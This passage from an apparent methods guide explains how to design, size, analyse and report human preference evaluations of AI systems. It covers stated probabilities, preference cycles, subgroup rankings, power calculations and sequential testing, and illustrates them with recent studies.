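If the strength of preference people report depended only on their temperament, it would not help predict what anyone else prefers. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two AI answers to the same prompt, said which was better, and rated the strength of their preference from 1 to 3.

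The researchers set aside one person's judgement of a pair of answers. They kept the case only if the other people, of whom there were at least two, all preferred the same answer. They then averaged the strength of those preferences and checked whether the person whose judgement they had set aside agreed.

| Average strength among the others | Judgements set aside | Share that agreed |
|---|---|---|
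| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the strongest category than in the weakest (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). In a larger part of the dataset (57,566 judgements), the difference was 4.2 points. Reported strength therefore contains some information about the answers, not just about the people judging them.

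The effect is small because the test leaves out every pair on which the others disagreed, so agreement was already high. Complete agreement in 3,929 judgements is also unusual for human opinions. It could result from how the dataset was assembled, for instance if its makers removed strongly conflicting judgements.

The result supports SPA only indirectly, because participants reported strength on a three-step scale, not probabilities, and judged single answers, not systems. Khorasani and colleagues add that it does not show that people's confidence is well calibrated or that the steps are equal. They also averaged the strength over several people, so they did not test whether a 3 from one person means the same as a 3 from another.

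### Certainty and the share of people

Even if everybody used probabilities correctly, the average would still combine how certain people are with how many of them prefer each system. Here are three groups of 100 participants, each with an average of 60% for X:

| Answers | Median | Share above 50% | p-value against an average of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers 60 | 60 | 100% | Practically 0 |
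| 60 people answer 100, and 40 answer 0 | 100 | 60% | 0.045 |
| 40 people answer 90, and 60 answer 40 | 40 | 40% | 0.0001 |

Most people in the third group lean towards Y, yet the test gives stronger evidence for X there than in the second group, where most people are certain that X is better. The calculation is correct, because the test checks only whether the average differs from 50%.

Averaging probabilities is like holding a vote in which each person's vote is weighted by how far their answer is from 50. In the third group, each supporter of X has a weight of 40 and each supporter of Y a weight of 10. This is reasonable if the 40 supporters of X noticed something the others missed. But they may just be bolder, and greater certainty does not mean they have more to gain from the better system.

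One participant who gives extreme answers can decide the result of a small study. If four people answer 99, 40, 40 and 40, the average is about 55, although three of them lean towards Y. If the first person tends to exaggerate and should have answered 70, the average falls to 47.5 and the result reverses.

If answers are well calibrated, an average of 60% is a forecast that about 60% of the participants would prefer X after reading enough outputs to be certain. But the forecast can be much less reliable in the first group than in the second, where people have already decided. If the doubts in the first group are unrelated, between 50 and 70 of the 100 people will probably end up preferring X. If everyone in that group has the same doubt, such as whether X often invents facts, all 100 may end up preferring the same system.

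A researcher should report the shares of answers above, at and below 50%, along with a chart of the individual answers. These shares are less sensitive than the average to how people use the scale. Suppose a participant believes the probability is p but answers f(p), where f is increasing and leaves 50% unchanged. However much f exaggerates or understates, the answer stays on the same side of 50% as p. So comparing people's answers in this way only requires that they agree on what 50% means.

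If a researcher uses only whether each answer is above or below 50, they could simply ask which system is better overall. Participants would still decide for themselves how to weigh good and bad outputs, which is the main theoretical advantage of SPA. The probabilities add information about how certain participants are, and only this added information requires them to use numbers in the same way.

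The median is a poor replacement for the average. For the four answers above it is 40, which reflects the majority, but it can change abruptly when people are divided. If 51 people answer 100 and 49 answer 0, the median is 100. If two of the 51 switch to 0, the median becomes 0.

A variant of the check for unequal steps shows whether the system favoured by the average depends on how much weight extreme answers get. For each distance d from the middle, the researcher compares the share of answers at or above 50 + d with the share at or below 50 − d. If X leads or ties at every distance, its average stays at or above 50 under any relabelling that keeps the answers in order and treats both sides of 50 alike. X passes this test in the first two groups. In the third, Y leads at distances up to 10 and X leads beyond that, up to 40, so the result depends on how much more a 90 should count than a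 40. Like the original check, this one assumes that the same relabelling suits everybody.

### When the averages form a cycle

With three or more systems, the averages may not produce a ranking. This can happen when three equally large groups rank systems X, Y and Z in different orders, and everyone is 90% sure which system in each pair is better.

| Group's ranking | Chance that X is better than Y | Chance that Y is better than Z | Chance that Z is better than X |
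|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Y, Z, X | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Z, X, Y | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Average | 63% | 63% | 63% |

On average, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, even though every participant's own ranking is consistent. If everyone gives probability p to each of their preferences, each average is (1 + p)/3, so the cycle becomes more pronounced as people become more certain. More data would not remove the cycle. With 30 people in each group, all three results would have a p-value of about 0.001.

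A researcher who compared only X with Y and Y with Z would wrongly conclude that X is the best of the three. Average ratings cannot form a cycle, because they place every system on a single scale, but that scale is meaningful only if participants rate in the same unit.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked about five of the ten possible pairs of five writers. Those five pairs link the writers in a ring, and the averages do not form a cycle in which each writer is judged better than the next. But the sizes of the averages do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which odds multiply. Under that model, the other four averages imply an 86% chance that human writers are better than ada, whereas the participants' average was 58%.

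SPA does not require the odds to multiply, and the order of the writers in the question may explain part of the gap. Still, a reader should not infer the result for one pair from the results for others. If a study is meant to produce a ranking, participants should judge every pair, and the researcher should report how many people ranked the systems in each order.

### Results for separate groups

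An average over everyone can also depend on who took part. Suppose hobby writers on average give X a 75% chance of being better than Y, and professional editors give it 35%. If each group makes up half of the sample, the overall average is 55%. If only a quarter are hobby writers, it is 45%, which favours Y. A publisher that employs only editors would need the editors' average of 35% rather than either overall figure.

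Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, using votes from Arena. The data had 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties, across 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes, then separate rankings for particular languages, language families and kinds of task.

The top five models in the overall ranking each moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in the rankings for language families. Grok-4, one of the five, came last of the 52 models for the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The overall ranking gave the winner at least a 70% chance in only about one vote in ten, but the rankings by language predicted votes in their own languages with much more confidence.

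Part of that improvement is probably not real. Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and a group needed only 50 votes to get a ranking. With so few votes on so many models, a ranking can fit chance patterns in the votes. But scores were much less spread out for random groups of votes than for languages, which suggests that language matters.

The paper's other figures are weaker evidence of conflict between groups. It gives the share of votes that cancel each other out as nearly two thirds in one place and 72% in another. But if one model beats another by 64 votes to 36, 72 of the 100 votes cancel out, even if every voter belongs to the same group and the split reflects only differences between prompts. Moondra and colleagues also found that five rankings together could account for over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking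 at the same level of confidence. However, a vote counts if any of the five rankings predicts it, and by that standard a ranking and its exact reverse would together account for every vote.

The researchers could not tell which votes came from the same person, so they could not separate lasting disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. In an SPA study, by contrast, the researcher knows who gave each answer and can ask about language, occupation or experience with AI. If the researcher also knows each group's share of the population, they can weight the group averages by those shares. In the example, the average would be 67% for a population of 80% hobby writers and 20% editors.

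The researcher should choose the groups before seeing the answers, since some split of the data will nearly always show a difference by chance. Each group also has to be large enough to give a precise average. If 20 people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points on either side of their average, so an average of 60% would be compatible with no preference.

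## Choosing a method, deciding how many people to ask, and reporting the result

The best method depends on the decision the study has to inform. A hospital deciding whether a translation system is good enough for its patients needs to ask a different question from a company ranking ten chatbots.

| Purpose | Question to ask | Summary to compute | Main assumption | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
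| Check whether a system meets a standard | "Could you give this translation to a patient without changing it?" | Share of outputs that pass, with serious failures counted separately | Participants draw the line in the same place | Participants pass very different shares of the same outputs |
| Rank similar systems | "Which of these two answers is better?" | Win rate for each pair, or Bradley–Terry scores | One score per system is enough to predict the choices | The predicted win rates miss the real ones, or majorities form a cycle |
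| Decide between two systems after some use | "Based on what you have read, what is the % chance that X is better than Y?" | Average stated probability, with the shares above, at and below 50% | Participants use percentages in the same way and have read enough | Answers to the question and its reverse don't add up to about 100%, or the average and the shares favour different systems |
| Measure how much better one system is | "How good is this output, from 0 (this bad example) to 100 (this good one)?" | Difference between average ratings, with everyone rating both systems | Equal steps and a common unit | The distributions of ratings cross, or standardising changes the winner |

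These signs can reveal a problem, but the assumption may be wrong even when none of them appear. For the decision in the third row, a researcher who doesn't need to know how certain people are can ask them which system is better overall.

Participants can also answer more than one kind of question about the same outputs. They might choose the better output for each of five prompts and then state the probability that X is the better system. The extra question takes only seconds because they have already read the outputs. However, their choices may influence their answer. If X wins most of the choices but most participants think Y is the better system, the researcher should look for rare, serious failures in X's outputs.

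### Rating first and comparing later

When there are many systems to compare, asking people to choose between pairs wastes effort on pairs of poor systems, while ratings are too coarse to separate the best ones. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents a method that combines the two. After each answer, it picks the next rating or paired choice to request, based on which should most reduce serious mistakes in the final selection.

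Simulations tested the method with 10 to 160 candidates and a budget equal to four ratings per candidate. Each rating was a thumbs up or down and was right 75% of the time. Choices between candidates were right 85% of the time, but each used two or three times as much of the budget as a rating. The method spent the first half of the budget mostly on ratings, then moved gradually to choices between candidates near the cutoff.

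Goldberger and Rudi measured the shortfall, or how much less the selected candidates were worth than the true best ones. Using only ratings made the shortfall 1.3 to 16 times as large as using both ratings and choices. Using only choices worked about as well as using both when a choice cost twice as much as a rating. When a choice cost three times as much, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with choices alone and by 43% to 88% with both.

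A simpler rule is to spend half the budget on ratings and half on choices. It did worse than the flexible method in 22 of 24 settings, but never by more than 29%. Someone with 40 versions of a chatbot can therefore reasonably rate them all, drop the clearly weak ones and compare the rest, though with two or three systems there is nothing to screen out.

These simulations involved no real people, and the simulated people all had the same taste. Making half of them stricter than the method assumed and half more lenient did little harm. But when they were more accurate than the method assumed, the shortfall with 160 candidates was 74% larger than under the right assumptions, so a researcher should first estimate people's accuracy in a small pilot.

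### How many people to ask

Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. To tell an average apart from 50%, they need about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) · s / d)²

independent answers, where d is the distance from 50% that they want to detect and s is the standard deviation of the answers. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 is the point below which 80% of a standard bell curve lies.

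For an average stated probability of 55% and a standard deviation of 25 points, this gives (2.8 × 25 / 5)² = 196 people. A larger spread requires many more people. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's story experiment, the answers about ada and human writers had a standard deviation of at least 33 points, which would raise the number to about 342. Detecting an average of 52.5% instead of 55% takes four times as many people. With the original 55% average and 25-point standard deviation, a study with five comparisons needs about 292 people if it has to pass the strictest Holm–Bonferroni threshold of 0.01.

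A paired choice counts as either 0% or 100%, so the standard deviation is about 50 points when the votes are nearly even. Detecting a win rate of 55% therefore takes (2.8 × 50 / 5)² = 784 independent votes.

Votes from the same person are rarely independent, because someone who likes X's style tends to keep choosing it. If each person votes m times and any two of their votes have a correlation of ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many votes as it would if all votes were independent. With five votes per person and a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1.8 × 784, or about 1,411, votes from 283 people.

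| Votes per person | People needed | Votes needed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 784 |
| 5 | 283 | 1,411 |
| 20 | 189 | 3,763 |
| 100 | 164 | 16,307 |

The study needs about 157 people (0.2 × 784), however often each person votes. These figures also assume that everyone gets different prompts. A correlation of 0.2 means that the probability of choosing X varies from person to person with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and a pilot can show whether that is realistic. The correlation can be much higher when an AI model does the judging. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings from one model were worth only one to two independent ratings.

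An average probability of 55% and a win rate of 55% measure different things, so needing 196 people for one and 784 votes for the other doesn't show that stated probabilities are four times as efficient. For example, everyone might have a 55% chance of preferring X's output on any prompt. If each person started with no idea of X's win rate, read five pairs and then worked out the chance that it is above 50%, their answers would average about 56%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The study would then need about 158 people. Together they would read 790 pairs, about as many as the 784 needed for votes, so fewer answers are enough only because each one summarises five comparisons.

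Studies that are too small also exaggerate the differences they do find. Card and colleagues describe a population in which 65% of people prefer system B. A study of 100 people has a better than 80% chance of detecting this preference, but a study of 25 has only about a 30% chance. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) must prefer B for the result to be significant, so every significant result in B's favour overstates the true figure of 65%.

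For more complicated designs, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The researcher generates artificial answers with an assumed difference and realistic variation between people and prompts, runs the planned test on them, and repeats this thousands of times. The power is the share of runs in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction. If the goal is a ranking, the researcher can instead count how often the simulated study recovers the correct order. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used this approach and found that 80 listeners were enough for a 90% chance of success. The final study had 106 listeners, who made 3,180 choices.

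### Treating both participants and prompts as samples

A study uses a few participants and a few prompts to draw conclusions about other people and other prompts. The participants and the prompts are therefore both samples, and collecting more of one doesn't make up for having too few of the other.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) showed how much this matters by re-examining their own study in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Eight language models had each summarised the same 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three Bangla speakers had each rated every summary from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. When the researchers averaged the three speakers' ratings and treated only the sentences as a sample, 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models were significant. When they treated the speakers as a sample too, none of the differences was significant.

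The speakers disagreed about which models were better. Leaving out one speaker changed the winner in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku, third overall, came first without one speaker and last without another. With only three people, the stricter test could easily miss real differences, so it doesn't show that the eight models are equally good. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 speakers, and that with three speakers, no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 may be too few, because the models' averages differed by less than we would expect from the speakers' disagreements alone, so the data show no clear sign of a real difference.

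The reason is visible in the formula for the standard error. If P people all judge the same Q prompts, the standard error of X's average lead over Y is

√(a²/P + b²/Q + c²/(P·Q)),

where a is the standard deviation of the lead between people, b is the standard deviation between prompts, and c is the remaining variation. More prompts reduce the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged.

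Suppose a and b are 10 points and c is 30. Three people who judge 290 prompts each provide 870 comparisons and a standard error of 5.9 points. Thirty people who judge 29 prompts each provide the same number of comparisons, but the standard error is only 2.8 points. A researcher who treated the first study's comparisons as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.1 points, and would find a significant difference about 71% of the time even if the population had no preference.

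Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated studies from real ratings to measure the effect of having the same people rate several items. In one dataset, groups of people had each rated a batch of 20 social media comments. The researchers first drew raters separately for each comment, which ignores this overlap, and then kept the batches and their raters together. Keeping them together at least doubled the number of ratings needed for a significant result on all eight measures they tried, and on four of them raised it from 500 to 2,500.

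*Who and What?* (2026) reports a similar change in a reanalysis of an older dataset. All the significant effects disappeared when the model allowed for differences between annotators as well as between items.

Researchers can analyse such data correctly in several ways. If everyone had different prompts, they can calculate each person's average lead and run a t-test on those averages. If everyone judged the same prompts, they can repeatedly redraw both the people and the prompts at random, with replacement, and recalculate the lead each time. Redrawing works badly when there are few people.

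A third option is a statistical model with terms for people and prompts. To compare systems, the model needs a term for how much each person favours one system over another, as well as a term for each person's harshness. In the emoji study, differences in these preferences removed the significant results. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) used only one term for each dialogue and one for each annotator, which suits its aim of measuring how reliably people score dialogues.

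### Time, reading load and order

Judging long outputs carefully takes time. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) had ten bilingual speakers mark errors in 540 translations and score them. Each translation took an average of 124 seconds in their new software and 145 seconds in an older tool, though the difference is uncertain with so few people. At 124 seconds each, one person would need almost seven hours to judge 100 translations from each of two systems.

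It is rarely best to have each person do as much as possible. If recruiting and instructing a person costs as much as f votes, the cheapest number of votes per person is

m = √(f · (1 − ρ)/ρ).

If the instructions take four minutes, each vote takes one minute and the correlation is 0.2, then m = 4 votes per person. The earlier study of a 55% win rate would then need 314 people and about 42 hours of their time. It would need 65 hours with one vote per person and 76 with twenty.

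Some studies require every participant to judge every answer. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), 47 volunteers evaluated ten models' answers to the same 62 questions. Each volunteer had two to four weeks to finish 620 evaluations, and the researchers could not find more than 47 people for such a task. This design can separate differences between people, questions and models. But the researchers' main power calculation treats only the 62 questions as a sample, so it doesn't show how much the result might change with 47 other people.

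Mixing the systems' outputs and randomising the prompt order matter more in long sessions. When Zouhar and Kocmi compared the two tools, they randomised which tool each person used first, switched tools after every three documents, and used different documents with each.

Assigning a fixed set of outputs to each person gives the researcher the most control, but leaves gaps if someone drops out. Letting everyone draw from a shared pool of outputs avoids the gaps, but a harsh participant may happen to see one system more often than another.

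### Choosing pairs while the votes come in

In an ordinary study, a researcher who tests for a difference after every batch of votes and stops at the first significant result will too often find a difference that doesn't exist. With five equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Zouhar and Kocmi's software therefore shows interim results only if the researcher asks for them.

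Other tests let the researcher check after every vote. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses one that works like a series of bets. In a simple version, the researcher starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 whenever X wins a vote and by 0.8 whenever Y wins, and declares X better if the score reaches 20. If X's true win rate is 50% or lower, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A second score, with the roles reversed, tests whether Y is better.

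If X's true win rate is 60%, the first score reaches 20 after roughly 150 votes on average, while a study of fixed size needs 196 votes for 80% power. Closer contests need many more votes, and at a win rate of 52% even the best choice of multipliers would require about 3,700.

To rank many models, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues combine this test with a standard sorting procedure, so they don't have to compare every pair. They allow a higher risk of error for pairs that take many judgements to separate, and a lower risk for pairs where a mistake would distort the ranking more. They also use a language model to predict which prompts will produce clear preferences, ask people about those prompts more often, and adjust the scores so that the result still applies to the intended mix of prompts.

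They tested the method on three existing collections of comparisons, and their better version used between 7% and 22% of the data. In the largest collection, with 46 models from Arena, it used 9.7% of the votes. Its ranking agreed with 61.0% of the votes on each pair, on average, compared with 62.6% for a Bradley–Terry ranking based on all the votes and 50% for a random order. No ranking could have agreed with more than 63.7%, and even that may be impossible because the majorities contained cycles.

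Most of the reduction in votes probably came from comparing fewer pairs and stopping early. Choosing prompts with a language model required fewer votes than choosing them at random in only 57% of the Arena trials. The researchers also replayed old data instead of recruiting people, and the method's guarantee assumes that votes are independent once the prompt is known. If one person casts many of the votes, the score can reach 20 because of that person's taste. A researcher using this kind of method should take one vote per person for each pair of systems and fix the stopping rule before collecting any votes.

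### What to report

Published studies often omit basic facts. Among the experiments with rating scales that Card and colleagues collected from a 2019 conference, 34% did not state how many ratings each output received, and 28% did not state how many people took part. For a reader to check a result, the report should contain:

- the exact question and instructions, including the labels on the scale and the definition of "better";
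- how many prompts and outputs each participant saw, how the researcher selected and ordered them, and how long participants took;
- who the participants were, how the researcher recruited and paid them, and how many answers each one gave;
- how many people each exclusion rule removed, whether the researcher set the rule in advance, and what the result would be without it;
- the full distribution of answers for each system or pair, including ties and "don't know" answers, and preferably the anonymised data with a code for each participant and prompt;
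- the statistical test or model, whether it treats both participants and prompts as samples, how it handles ties, and how many comparisons it corrects for;
- the difference the study was designed to detect, and its chance of detecting it.

The last item is useful even when the answer is unflattering. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, includes a completed questionnaire about its human evaluation. It lists five paid experts and a power of 0.33 for comparing the two best automatic measures, so readers can see that a non-significant difference between those measures would mean very little.

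The report should also show whether the ranking stays the same under a second reasonable analysis, chosen in advance. For ratings, this could be an ordered-probit model or a comparison of standardised scores. For paired choices, the researcher can run the analysis once with ties counted as half wins and once with ties left out. For stated probabilities, they can compare the average with the shares of people who answered above and below 50%.

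Models that used more emojis had received higher ratings, so in their second analysis Sadab and Sakhawat compared two models only when both had used the same number of emojis for the same sentence. In these 2,599 comparisons, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first, and the new ranking had almost no correlation with the old one. The new ranking isn't necessarily correct, because extra emojis may sometimes express a sentence's emotion better, and the ratings still came from only three people. A researcher who has two defensible analyses with different winners should report both and name neither model as the best.
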